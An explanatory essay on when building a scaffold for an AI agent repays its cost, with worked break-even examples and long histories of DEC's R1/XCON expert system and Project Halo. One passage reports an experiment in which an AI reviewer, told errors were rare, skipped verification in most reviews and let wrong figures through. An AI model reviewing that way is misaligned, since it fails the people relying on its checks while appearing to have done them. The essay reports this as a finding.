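# When building a scaffold for an AI agent costs as much as doing the task

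## What a scaffold is and when it repays its cost

A scaffold is everything built around an AI model so that it can do a particular kind of work: the instructions, the tools, the order of steps, the stored notes and the checks on the result. Building one takes time from people who know the work, sometimes as much as doing the work themselves would have. Companies had this problem with the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, and it has returned with the AI agents of the 2020s. It now also affects whether people can hand over to AI the work of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what their makers intend.

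### Model, agent and scaffold

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers train a model on billions or trillions of examples, adjusting the strengths of its internal connections whenever it makes a mistake. On its own, a model answers one prompt and stops. It keeps no memory between calls, and although it can write a request to open a file, other software has to open the file. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, distinguishes the model, which turns text into text, from an agent, which is the model plus whatever lets it act.

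In practice, an agent runs in a loop. A program calls the model, carries out the action specified in the model's output, and calls the model again with the result, until the task is finished. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "agent" only for AI that can plan, adapt over several uncertain steps, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight.

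The scaffold is everything in the agent except the model. Many engineers call it a "harness". Hugging Face prefers "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that runs them, but acknowledges that products such as Claude Code use "harness" for all of it. The distinction hardly matters for cost, since someone has to build both.

Take an agent that handles refunds for an online shop, a case that Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses to explain how to test agents. Its tools let it look up the refund policy, verify the customer's identity, pay the refund and send a confirmation. A working scaffold would need more than tools:

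- a prompt that sets the tone and tells the model when to pass a customer to a person;
- a workflow that puts the identity check before the payment;
- memory of what the customer wrote earlier;
- domain facts, for instance that sale items can come back only within 14 days;
- checks, such as a $100 limit on refunds and a test that the ticket really closed.

Birgitta Böckeler (2026), in *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, sorts the parts of a scaffold by when they act. Guides steer the agent before it acts, and sensors check what it has done so that it can correct itself. An agent with only sensors keeps repeating its mistakes, but without sensors nobody finds out whether the guides worked. Sensors matter for cost because a person doesn't have to look for the errors they catch.

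The refund agent has a domain scaffold, one that contains knowledge of a single field or kind of task. A minimal scaffold has little more than the loop, a general prompt and a few general tools such as a command line. One minimal scaffold serves thousands of different tasks, so the building cost per task is very small. For a domain scaffold, the benefits on its own kind of task have to cover the whole cost of building it.

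### The break-even count

How many tasks does that take? Five quantities settle it. One is a success rate, and the other four are costs in the same unit, hours or dollars:

- *h*, the cost of one task without the scaffold;
- *r*, the cost of running the scaffold on one task and checking the result;
- *m*, the upkeep per task, meaning corrections and extensions to the scaffold while it is in use;
- *p*, the share of tasks on which the scaffold succeeds;
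- *B*, the build cost, which people spend before the scaffold does anything useful.

Suppose that checking catches every failure and that a person then redoes the task by hand. Every task costs *r* + *m*, and a share 1 − *p* of them costs a further *h*. The average task with the scaffold therefore costs *r* + *m* + (1 − *p*)·*h*, against *h* without it. Subtract one from the other:

saving per task = *p*·*h* − *r* − *m*

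break-even count = *B* / (*p*·*h* − *r* − *m*)

Suppose a task takes an expert 8 hours by hand. A scaffold for it takes 40 hours to build. After that, each task takes 1.5 hours to run the scaffold and check its output, plus half an hour of upkeep.

| Success rate *p* | Saving per task | Break-even count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4 hours | 10 tasks |
| 0.5 | 2 hours | 20 tasks |
| 0.25 | 0 hours | never |

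At a 25% success rate, the scaffold saves two hours on the average task but takes two hours to run, check and maintain. The number of tasks needed to recover the building time rises steeply as the success rate falls toward 25%, and is already 100 at 30%. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a formal model in which a worker redoes the task after catching an AI error. The model has a similar threshold, where small changes in the worker's or the AI's ability switch the best choice from doing the task by hand to delegating it, with or without checks.

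Whether the saving is positive doesn't depend on the build cost, so a scaffold with a 25% success rate would be useless even if it were free. The essayist Gwern makes the same point about delegation in general in *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard*. Gwern asks people who can't find a use for AI whether they could outsource the task to a person who worked for free. If a writer emails each draft to an assistant for copyediting, and explaining, waiting and reviewing take up the time the help was meant to save, then "you don't want to pay even $0 for it". If a free human wouldn't help, a lack of machine intelligence can't be the explanation, because the human is intelligent.

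OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides measurements that fit the formula. It compares model outputs with the work of experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. On 220 of the tasks, the professional needed 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's output took 109. The paper then estimates the time for an expert who tries the model once and does the task personally if the output isn't good enough. GPT-5 beat the professional's work 39% of the time. With about 4.5 minutes of running time, the expert saves 0.39 × 404 − 109 − 4.5, or 44 minutes per task, and is 1.12 times as fast. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time, and an expert who used it would have lost an hour per task.

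Both models are long out of date, and newer ones win far more often, but a higher win rate doesn't reduce the 109 minutes. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates that if an expert reviews every output, even a model that never failed could make the expert at most about 3.6 times as fast. OpenAI's announcement gave a figure of roughly 100 times, which is the speed of the model alone. The lower figure of 1.12 is probably too low, since it assumes the expert redoes every losing draft from scratch, and many of those drafts needed only a repair.

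Build cost is also easy to understate, because people remember the scaffolds that worked. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), an AI wrote fixed programs for robot tasks, and the median successful attempt cost $6.69. Most attempts failed, and some of the failures cost over $100 each. The whole effort cost $55 for each of the seven programs that passed, about eight times the median for a successful attempt. *B* should be this higher figure, because it includes the failed attempts.

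### Choosing the alternative

The value of *h* depends on how the task would be done without the scaffold. The alternative is often the same model with a minimal scaffold, which may already do the task passably, rather than a person. A domain scaffold should get credit only for what it adds, so *h* has to be the cost of whichever is cheaper, the person or the minimally scaffolded model. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) builds this rule into its measure. It divides the cost of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds, which gives the expected cost of a correct answer, and then takes the minimum over all available models and a human expert. By this measure, two popular add-ons, taking a majority vote over a model's repeated answers and having it revise its own answer, rarely justified their cost on the models of early 2025.

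In the invented example, suppose the plain agent succeeds on half the tasks, with the same 1.5 hours for running and checking. If a person redoes the failures, each task takes an average of 1.5 + 0.5 × 8 = 5.5 hours, so *h* falls from 8 to 5.5. At a 75% success rate the scaffold now saves about 2.1 hours per task, and the break-even count rises from 10 to 19. Even 19 is optimistic, because it holds only if the plain agent takes over the tasks the scaffold fails on and does as well on them as on any others. If those are the hard tasks and a person has to do them, the domain scaffold takes 4 hours per task against the plain agent's 5.5, so it saves 1.5 hours and the break-even count is 27.

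The number of runs a scaffold needs to repay its cost can vary greatly depending on whether it replaces a person or a plain agent. In *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) had a model turn records of an agent's successful runs into fixed workflows for three phone chores, such as moving one alarm and disabling the rest. Each workflow cost between 6 and 13 cents to produce, which is less than the cost of half a minute of a person's time at $20 an hour, so it would repay its cost on the first use if it replaced a person. But the plain agent did the same chores for a fraction of a cent each, so the workflows needed 31, 41 and 50 runs to repay their cost when they replaced the agent.

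Some scaffolds never repay their cost, however often they are used. *EvoClawBench* (2026) tested written "skills", packages of instructions for a kind of task, on a subset of 12 tasks. The skills never broke even in money, because a run with the skill was no cheaper than a run without it. They did break even in elapsed time, after 14 uses for skills written in advance and 9 for skills written after a first run. The test was small and used one small model, but it shows that a sensible-looking addition can easily cost more than it saves.

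People disagree about how much a domain scaffold usually adds. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, says that a simple scaffold captures most of the value for most applications, but that specialised ones have done impressive things in narrow areas. In one example of a simple scaffold, Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points with a general prompt that told it to check its files before submitting them and contained no knowledge of any occupation. On a 404-minute task, that gain is worth about 20 minutes.

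### Unnoticed failures and short lives

The example so far assumes that checking catches every failure. Suppose the owner of the invented scaffold, which has a 75% success rate, stops checking, and *r* drops from 1.5 hours to 0.5. The measured time saved rises from 4 hours per task to 7, but one output in four is wrong and gets used anyway.

Lijo measures this trade-off by the break-even defect cost, which is the time saved per task divided by the extra errors per task that slip through. Here it is 7 / 0.25, or 28 hours. If a wrong output sets back whoever eventually finds it by more than 28 hours, the unchecked scaffold is worse than none, and above 12 hours the owner would have done better to keep checking. This assumes the expert makes no errors, which favors the expert. Lijo applies the measure to a published experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model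 handled it badly. One group finished in 26 minutes instead of 38 and was right 60% of the time instead of 84.5%. The assistance saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than 47 minutes to put right, which is longer than the task itself took.

People stop checking when they trust the output too much, and AI reviewers can do the same. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. It let no errors through when it was told the true rate. When it was told the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with errors. Overestimating *p* therefore makes the scaffold look worth building and also leads reviewers to skip the checks that would have corrected the estimate.

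A scaffold repays the work of building it only if it stays useful beyond the break-even number of tasks. If the invented scaffold at 75% becomes worthless after six tasks, its owner recovers 24 of the 40 hours and loses the other 16. A scaffold can become obsolete when the tasks change, as when the shop rewrites its refund rules, or when a better model makes it unnecessary. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up long tasks too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could take in, so they added resets to the scaffold to prevent this. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that when they used the scaffold with Claude Opus 4.5, the behaviour was gone and the resets "had become dead weight".

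A better model can make a working scaffold not worth maintaining by improving the plain agent. Suppose a new model raises the plain agent's success rate in the example from 50% to 70%, while the domain scaffold's stays at 75%. If a person redoes the failures, the scaffold's five-point lead saves 0.4 hours per task, but its upkeep takes 0.5. The scaffold needs a lead of more than six points to justify its upkeep. Without one, any of the original 40 hours not yet recovered are lost.

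### When encoding costs as much as doing

Putting expertise into a scaffold can cost as much as using the expertise directly, and this happens in at least three ways.

A scaffold always saves less than *h* on any one task, because the success rate cannot exceed 100% and checking takes some time. If the task occurs only once, a scaffold that takes as long to build as the task takes to do therefore cannot break even. A second task can be enough, as in the example with *B* at 8 hours and a 75% success rate. But when the alternative takes little time or money, a task can recur two dozen times without the scaffold breaking even. García-Carrasco and colleagues worked with between 24 and 27 distinct versions of each phone chore. If a user had needed each version once, none of the three workflows would have reached its break-even count.

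A complete instruction may already contain the answer. Gwern describes writing a short essay on the idea that cats suddenly bite during petting because it sets off their drive to catch prey. Given one sentence with that idea, the models of late 2024 produced text that would have taken more time to edit than it saved. For a usable draft, they would have needed the idea itself, Gwern's earlier writing on cats, the right anecdotes from years of clippings, the house style and the place where the piece belonged. By the time Gwern had supplied all that, there was "not much left for the LLM to do". GDPval's prompts also took time to write, because each one gives the full context of the task. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. The 109 minutes of review do not include the time somebody spent writing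 the other 58%, which an accurate *r* would include.

Gwern still thinks a system with access to the clippings and the old essays could have drafted the piece from one sentence, and Gwern would pay $100 each for perhaps ten such drafts a month. Such a system is a domain scaffold, and drafts worth $1,000 a month could justify a good deal of work to build it. The notes and style need encoding only once because they are the same for every essay. With any scaffold, the writer still has to come up with a new idea for each essay.

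The missing knowledge may also become apparent only after the agent fails. Experts leave out what they do without thinking, and builders cannot ask about gaps they do not know exist. *Agent Harness Engineering* (2026) recommends engineering a fix for every mistake the agent makes, so that it never makes that mistake again. Anthropic likewise advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 test tasks drawn from real failures. The advice is sound, but it means that nobody can know beforehand how much work the scaffold will take, and much of that work will come later as upkeep. In tests by García-Carrasco and colleagues, workflows built from one recorded run solved 4 of 10 new alarm tasks and 2 of 10 song-deletion tasks, because a builder cannot tell from one run which details will vary. With three runs, the workflows solved all ten tasks of each kind. Phone chores vary in two or three ways, and three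 examples happened to cover them. Where new exceptions keep appearing, each one requires an expert's attention again, as it did for the people who maintained R1, the rule-based program that configured computers at Digital Equipment in the 1980s.

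## A rule-based program that configured computers at Digital Equipment

R1 was a program of if-then rules that worked out how to assemble a computer from the parts on a customer's order. Digital Equipment Corporation, a large American computer maker, put it into regular use in January 1980 under the name XCON, and its staff were still adding rules seven years later. R1 had no language model, so its rules did all the work that a scaffold now shares with a model. Much like a scaffold today, it took experts and programmers time to build and then needed years of corrections. It is one of the clearer cases in which that effort was worth it.

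John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote most of the early program. McDermott (1980) explains the name with a joke in the short conference paper *R1*: "Four years ago I couldn't even say 'knowledge engineer', now I ..." A knowledge engineer is a programmer who questions experts and writes their knowledge as rules.

### Placing a circuit board

Digital let its customers choose their own parts, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind, and somebody had to work out how to fit each one together. *The Formative Years*, McDermott's 1981 history of the project, describes this job for the VAX-11/780, the first computer R1 configured. A typical system had about 90 components, including cabinets, disk drives, cables and circuit boards. Technical editors in the assembly plants drew a diagram of each system for the technicians who built it. About one order in five was incomplete.

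The constraints were fussy but definite. McDermott (1980) gives an example in *R1*, a longer technical report with the same short title. Circuit boards plugged into backplanes, which are rows of slots, and the backplanes sat in a box with room for five four-slot backplanes. The box had two voltage regulators, one for the first two four-slot backplanes and one for the rest, and all the boards in a backplane had to draw power from the same regulator. A nine-slot backplane could usually replace two four-slot ones, but not the second and third, because those were on different regulators.

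One of R1's rules, PUT-UB-MODULE-6, deals with a multiplexer, a module of one or more boards that connects terminals to the computer. Its conditions, in plainer words than the original, are:

- the current subtask is putting modules into backplanes;
- the program has picked the module to place next, and it is a multiplexer;
- the module doesn't yet have any panel space in the cabinet;
- the program has a record of the type and number of slots the module needs;
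- a backplane of the right type has that many slots free;
- the program has a record of that backplane's current load and its position in the box.

If all of these hold, the rule changes the current subtask to checking that there is enough panel space for a multiplexer.

R1 kept a working memory, a list of facts about the order and the layout so far. An interpreter, the software that ran the rules, compared every rule with that list, picked one whose conditions all held, and carried out its action, which changed the list. It then repeated the process. When PUT-UB-MODULE-6 fired, it changed the current subtask, which made its own first condition false and allowed the rules about panel space to fire. If two rules applied and one matched all the facts the other did plus some more, the interpreter chose that more specific rule. A programmer could therefore add an exception without changing the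 general rule.

R1 took an average of 1,056 rule firings to configure an order. It rarely had to backtrack, because the facts it had at each step were enough to pick a correct next move, except when it was putting certain modules in sequence. About three rules could have come next at a typical step, so a program that guessed and backed out of its wrong guesses would have had an enormous number of paths to try.

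### Less than a person-year

Digital had already tried and failed to automate the job, three times according to *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986). In December 1978 McDermott spent several days there learning the basics from Dick Caruso, an engineer who had already broken the job into subtasks, and went home with two manuals. The prototype took about three person-months to build, had about 250 rules, and could configure simple orders correctly. Digital had been unwilling to fund the project, but it agreed to support further work after a demonstration in April 1979.

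From the prototype's mistakes on harder orders, McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. That guess led to a commitment to deliver, by the end of September, a program that configured at least 75% of orders correctly. McDermott met the deadline with a day and a half to spare. By then the program had about 750 rules, so the prototype had contained only about a third of what it needed. Meanwhile, Digital had to build a database of all 420 parts that a VAX customer could order. It had no single source for the eight or so facts R1 needed about each part, and collecting them took about three more person-months. In total, R1 took a little under a person-year of work before it could begin to replace human experts.

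That figure is probably a bit low for what it took to build the program. It leaves out the three failed attempts and presumably also Caruso's earlier analysis of the task, which gave McDermott a head start.

Testing took a lot of expert time too. In October and November 1979, Digital gave R1 its 50 most recent orders, and a team of six experts reviewed the output. McDermott reports that they spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the others, which makes 58 hours. If all six examined every order together, the test took 348 person-hours, or about two months of full-time work for one person.

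The experts found 12 mistakes. All were easy to fix, and ten were in details too fine for the human editors to have worked out. Twelve mistakes can affect at most 12 orders, so R1 configured at least 38 of the 50 correctly, or 76%. The orders came in groups of ten, and McDermott and an engineer at Digital corrected the program between groups, which made the test slightly easier. The experts were still extremely impressed. They thought R1 would probably do better than people, whose attention lapses.

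### Knowledge that came out only after a mistake

The growth from 250 rules to 750 surprised McDermott. The prototype could already do the basic task, so the special cases needed twice as much knowledge as the task itself.

Much of this knowledge was not in any manual or other document, and the experts could not simply list it. When McDermott asked them to describe the job, they described its subtasks and the order in which they did them. That knowledge was reliable, but only 96 of the 480 rules McDermott extracted from them were about when to begin a subtask. The other 384 were about exactly when and how to extend a half-finished layout.

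Details of that sort tended to come up when an expert noticed a mistake in R1's output. McDermott would find the rule responsible and ask what was wrong with its conditions, then either change the rule or split it into two rules for situations the program had been treating as one. A mistake also reminded the expert of related cases, so one conversation could produce several rules.

The experts also didn't know when they had finished explaining a task. They swore that they had told McDermott everything about two of the subtasks, so he wrote those as fixed procedures instead of rules. But they had left things out, and a later version replaced the procedures with about 25 rules.

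The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit, meaning that people know more than they can tell. Someone can pick out a familiar face in a crowd but cannot say how, so questioning them would not produce a usable rule. R1's experts could not recite what they knew either, but they could recognise a bad layout and explain what was wrong with it, and the explanation fitted into an if-then rule.

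Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of the field, called the practical problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. On this view, the slow work of getting knowledge out of experts and into the program limits the building of an expert system more than programming or computer speed does. Birmingham and Klinker (1993), in *Knowledge-acquisition tools with explicit problem-solving models*, explain why this work is slow. The knowledge engineer has to learn a lot about the expert's job, the expert often struggles or is unable to explain the reasoning behind a decision, and in many fields the knowledge keeps changing. Project Halo later put the cost of this work at about $10,000 for each page of a chemistry textbook.

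One remedy was software that questioned the expert directly. A programmer worked out a method for a type of problem once, and the software then asked the expert for the facts the method needed. People used one such tool, Salt, to build a system that configured elevators and another that scheduled tasks in an engineering department. These tools saved programming, and some of them caught gaps and contradictions as the expert typed. But somebody still had to analyse the task beforehand, and a space on a form usually did not remind an expert of a forgotten special case.

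Engineers at Xerox took a different approach with Pride, a program that helped design the paper paths inside copiers. According to Bobrow and colleagues, the engineers assumed that some design knowledge would always be missing, so they built an assistant instead of an automatic designer. When Pride's own advice didn't lead to an acceptable design, it prompted the engineer using it for input. This approach saves less labour, but the program can be useful before its builders have found every special case.

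### The cost of keeping it right

At first, the technical editor for VAX-11/780 systems acted as R1's "supervisor" and checked every diagram before it went to the technicians. Digital then set up a group of 12 to look after the program: a manager, three people who collected data on parts, five who worked on the rules, and three who fitted R1 into the way the company's departments worked. The five who worked on the rules each needed about three months to become proficient in the programming language. Polit, a member of Digital's AI staff, writes in *R1 and Beyond* that the group needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, before it could take over the maintenance. Digital later set up training for this kind of work, with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

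People at Digital had expected R1 to configure at least 90% of orders correctly soon after the test, but from May to December 1980 the plants filed problem reports on about 40% of orders, which disturbed many people. The reports split about evenly among five causes: errors in the parts database, wrong rules, missing rules, mistakes in entering the order, and confusion by whoever filed the report. Only the first three were faults in R1, so the program was wrong on about 24% of orders, compared with at most 24% in the test.

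The comparison is rough, since orders became more complex during 1980 and R1 took on a second model of VAX in October. Still, it suggests that the test had measured R1's ability fairly accurately and that people had hoped for too much improvement too soon. McDermott explains that 50 orders were a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so R1 was "still a very inexperienced configurer". The reports that weren't R1's fault also took work, because someone had to read each one to find that out.

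The additions had left the program untidy. In the first half of 1980, McDermott and three colleagues rewrote it, which took about four person-months. The new version could do more than the old one and had about 500 rules instead of 750. Some of the old rules tested for things that never needed testing, and elsewhere a single general rule could replace many narrow ones. Nobody could have written the shorter version first, because it depended on knowledge gained gradually from mistakes. McDermott expected R1 to need at least one more rewrite.

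By December 1980 R1 was back up to about 850 rules. About 100 of the 350 new rules filled gaps that the problem reports had exposed, and the other 250 were added because people wanted R1 to do something new. In July, for instance, a plant manager complained that R1 added the missing parts to incomplete orders. McDermott was shocked, because this had been one of the main reasons for building R1. But the plant assembled whatever it could from an incomplete order while it asked the customer about the rest, so R1 had to configure such orders a second time without the additions. That change took about 50 rules and almost a person-month of work. Special guidelines for customers who bought many nearly identical systems took another 100 rules, and floor plans for computer rooms took 100 more.

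R1 grew for years after that. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that about half of its rules changed every year and that the program was becoming harder to change, although it still performed satisfactorily. Digital designed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing a successor in it.

| Date | Number of rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
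| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
| Mid-1980, after the rewrite | 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
| 1983–84 | 2,500 | Polit |
| 1986 | 3,500 | Bobrow and colleagues |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

With 6,200 rules, a 50% yearly change meant changing about 3,100 rules a year, four times as many as the whole program had when it passed its test. Wright (1993) cites a similar estimate from Digital, that 40% to 50% of the product knowledge changed each year, and considers the effort of keeping the rules up to date the method's most serious drawback. R1 remained useful for a long time, but a typical rule lasted only about two years before somebody had to revise it.

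Not all of this work was strictly upkeep. According to Bobrow and colleagues, about half of the rules that Digital had added by 1986 refined what R1 already did. About 35% dealt with new types of computer, including the PDP-11, an older and more complicated line, and about 15% gave R1 new duties, such as laying out cables. The second half extended what R1 could do, so its cost is closer to a series of new build costs.

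Digital nearly cancelled R1 three times. Bobrow and colleagues attribute this to the word "expert", which led people to expect the program to be right from the start. McDermott had a related worry, that R1's supporters thought they would one day finish it. McDermott wrote that a program has no bugs once it is finished, but that experts are finished only when they die.

### Whether it paid

By the break-even formula, R1 would have saved time only if a technical editor took more than 25 hours to configure a system, even if the program never made a mistake. R1 configured just over 500 orders in the first half of 1980, or about 1,000 a year. Upkeep by twelve people at 2,000 hours a year each comes to 24,000 hours, or 24 hours per order, and checking the output adds another hour. It seems unlikely that editors took that long, since experts could check a finished configuration in about an hour.

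At ten times as many orders, however, upkeep falls to 2.4 hours per order, and R1 saves time on any order that takes an editor more than about three and a half hours. The group's work depended mostly on how many products Digital sold and how often they changed, so each extra order added little work. A company with the same product line and a tenth of the customers would have needed nearly the same staff. The upkeep term in the formula, *m*, therefore depends heavily on volume. By the end of 1980 all of Digital's assembly plants in the United States were using R1, and by 1986 it configured over 97% of the orders for VAX-11 systems.

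Besides saving time, R1 reduced errors, which meant earlier payment. Customers paid only once their machine worked, and if an order went out with a part missing, they had to wait for it. R1 also configured systems in a more consistent style than the editors had, so the factory could adjust its work to suit. In the formula, *h* has to include the cost of the editors' errors as well as their hours.

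Digital itself supplied the largest estimate of the savings. A text from the University of Auckland reports the company's claim that R1 saved about $40 million a year in the cost of errors. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gives $25 million a year. Digital had some reason to favour a large number, because it sold computers to AI developers and wanted to sell them software too, and Polit notes that R1 gave it the image of a leading practitioner of AI. There was also little independent evidence to compare with the claim. Sviokla (1989), in *A Field-Based Investigation into the Effect of Expert System Use*, observed that little of the research on such programs evaluated how commercial systems affected the performance of the organisations that used them.

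R1 would have paid for itself even if the claimed savings of $25 million a year were badly inflated. Bobrow and colleagues estimated that turning the 1980 prototype into the 1986 product took more than 50 person-years. At an assumed $100,000 per person-year, that work cost a little more than $5 million, which the claimed savings would repay in under three months. Savings a tenth as large would have repaid it in about two years.

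The person-year spent building the original program was about 2% of the labor Digital had put into it by 1986, so the initial build was a poor guide to the total. Polit, writing about expert systems in general, thought maintenance was probably the largest cost.

### Why this task suited the method

McDermott attributed some of R1's success to luck. The team almost started with the PDP-11, which had more than ten times as many parts and vaguer constraints. McDermott believed that if they had, Digital would probably never have adopted R1. The VAX-11/780 was "a perfect size". Configuring it took enough knowledge to make the program worth having, but not so much that the first version took years, and skeptics could see the program improving.

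The constraints were also easy to express as rules. Most came from physical facts about slots, power and cable lengths, so experts could agree on whether a layout met them. The program could build a layout one part at a time without undoing earlier steps, so a new rule seldom upset the old ones. Orders differed but drew on the same catalogue. A rule written for one customer's multiplexer would apply to every later customer who bought one, so a few hours of an expert's time could save at least as much work later.

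Perhaps most important, the mistakes were easy to see. An expert could find one on a diagram in about an hour, and if the expert missed it, the technician building the machine might well notice. Two thirds of R1's rules in September 1979 came after the prototype, largely from conversations about its mistakes. Where a mistake takes months to show, or experts disagree about whether it is one, those conversations can't happen, and the special cases that experts know never become rules.

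### The decline of expert systems

R1's success encouraged other companies, and by the early 1980s the press was full of stories about AI. But at a 1984 conference panel, recorded in *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who built R1, who was also on the panel) described "deep unease" among people who had been in the field for more than a few years. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the boom as a bubble inflated by government funding and dates the real "AI winter", a slump in money and interest, to the late 1980s. Senator, in *Implications for AI Research*, compares that boom with the current one in language models and points out that a bust hurts research funding as well as business.

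In 2018 the Computer History Museum asked some of the people who had run expert-system companies why their industry declined, and the transcript, *AI* (2018), shows that they disagreed. Feigenbaum recalled asking the president of Fujitsu Laboratories, a keen supporter of AI, in 1987 what message to take back to the United States. The president replied, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." Burt Grad, the moderator, disagreed, arguing that it was possible to get the knowledge because companies such as Schlumberger, the oilfield services firm, had gone on to build such systems for themselves. He thought the question was why the vendors hadn't made money from it.

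Doug Lenat, who had advised a vendor named Inference, blamed the tools. Customers turned off the advanced features because they were too complicated, and what remained didn't do enough to be cost-effective. Brad Allen, who had worked at Inference, thought that government money had misled everybody. The company sold a million dollars' worth of its product in the month after it shipped, but the buyers were all early adopters, who tried it and decided that it was too expensive or that they could do the work in-house. Paul Harmon, who wrote a newsletter about the industry, thought that there had never been much of a market. A knowledge base goes out of date within a year or two unless somebody maintains it, and a simpler kind of program is often enough. Others blamed the chief executives they had hired, or investors who wanted to sell the companies.

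These are memories from 30 years later, and most of the speakers had a stake in the companies, which may be why they put much of the blame on customers and hired managers. The explanations from Fujitsu and from Harmon agree best with what R1 cost. They also help explain something that puzzled Thomas Haigh, one of the historians at the meeting. Haigh noticed that many of the companies had found real customers and reached revenues of $10 million to $30 million. They had set out to sell a general engine for any field, much as database companies did, but most became service firms for a single field.

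R1 also had a general engine, the rule language OPS. It came out of research funded by the US Defense Department, and any other company could have used it for its own rules. Digital's 50 person-years went mostly into knowledge of Digital's products, which was worth almost nothing to anyone else. A vendor with a general engine was therefore selling the cheap part of an expert system. The customer still had to provide the experts, pay for the upkeep, and have enough similar work to spread the cost over, and few customers had as much similar work as Digital.

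## Encoding a chemistry textbook at $10,000 a page

Project Halo was an attempt to write textbook science as formal logic, so that a program could work out answers that weren't in the book. Vulcan, which ran Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's business and charitable projects, paid for it. Vulcan's long-term aim was a "Digital Aristotle", a program that would contain much of the world's scientific knowledge, tutor students and help researchers. The project began in 2002 with a pilot on about 70 pages of a college chemistry textbook.

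Digital used R1 thousands of times to answer one kind of question about one catalogue of parts. But exam questions about a single page of chemistry can take hundreds of forms. The Halo teams couldn't prepare for each form, so they had to encode the chemistry itself.

Three teams took part: SRI International, a Californian research institute working with Boeing and the University of Texas at Austin; Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, a huge collection of common-sense facts; and Ontoprise, a software company. According to UT Austin's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*, Vulcan gave the teams about equal funding and four months each to build their systems. It then tested the systems on 100 new questions in the style of the Advanced Placement (AP) exam, which American high-school students take to earn college credit. The subject was fairly easy, because Vulcan picked pages that needed no diagrams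 and no reasoning about uncertain facts.

### From a page to a rule

*A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry* (Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2004) describes how the SRI team worked. The textbook's material on precipitates, the solids that can form when two solutions mix, went through four groups of people.

Specialists in knowledge representation first spent about four person-months deciding how to describe a reaction, a solution or a chemical law in logic. Meanwhile, chemists spent six person-months condensing the 70 pages into a 35-page list of terms and laws. Three of their laws concern precipitates. A table in the book shows which ionic compounds dissolve. A precipitate forms when at least one product of a reaction doesn't dissolve. When two ionic compounds react, the positive ion (cation) of each joins the negative ion (anion) of the other.

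Knowledge engineers then spent 15 person-months turning the list into logic. In simplified notation, the rule for swapping partners looks like this:

```
METATHESIS REACTION
if    reaction R starts from two ionic compounds, A and B
then  R produces  cation of A + anion of B
      and         cation of B + anion of A
```

Another rule defined a precipitate as any insoluble product of a reaction. The engineers encoded about 150 laws and 65 terms, and a single law sometimes needed as many as 40 rules. They wrote tests for single rules and for combinations of rules, and ran the whole set every day.

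Finally, an "explanation engineer" spent three person-months attaching English sentences to the rules, because Vulcan gave as many marks for the explanation as for the answer. Much of the chemistry therefore had to be written twice, in logic and in English, and the software could not check that the two versions agreed.

One exam question was about what happens when someone mixes nickel nitrate with sodium hydroxide. The program identified both as ionic compounds and applied the swapping rule to get nickel hydroxide and sodium nitrate. It then looked up nickel hydroxide in the encoded table, found it was insoluble, and correctly classified it as a precipitate. No one had programmed in this particular pair of chemicals, so the rules worked as their builders intended.

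The work took 28 person-months, or about 67 hours a page at 2,000 hours a year. At that pace, a student would need more than two years of full-time study to finish the 70 pages. The project estimated the cost at about $10,000 a page, or $700,000 for each team.

### The exam

After four months the teams handed over their systems, and Vulcan locked them on its own servers before it released the questions. The programs couldn't read English, so each team spent the next two weeks translating the exam into its own logical language, and a committee checked that the translations didn't hint at the answers. For the nickel question, SRI's engineers described the reaction and its ingredients, then wrote a separate logical test for each of the five choices. Three chemistry professors graded the results.

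| Team | Answers correct | Marks for explanation | Who encoded the chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRI | 49% | 36% | Knowledge engineers and chemists |
| Ontoprise | 44% | 32% | Knowledge engineers |
| Cycorp | 37% | 24% | Knowledge engineers |

SRI's 49% corresponds to a grade of 3 on the AP's five-point scale, which was close to the average student's grade and enough for credit at some good universities. The grade is an extrapolation, because the 70 pages covered only about a ninth of the AP chemistry syllabus and students had to know all of it. SRI still did better than Vulcan expected. The company had privately set the bar high enough to expose the technology's weaknesses.

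The scores fell as the questions moved away from standard calculations. SRI's system got 70% on multiple choice, 42% on questions that asked for detailed answers, and 35% on free-form questions, some of which deliberately went beyond the syllabus. All three systems failed a question about the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of the formula. They stored the two numbers differently but had no method for explaining a difference.

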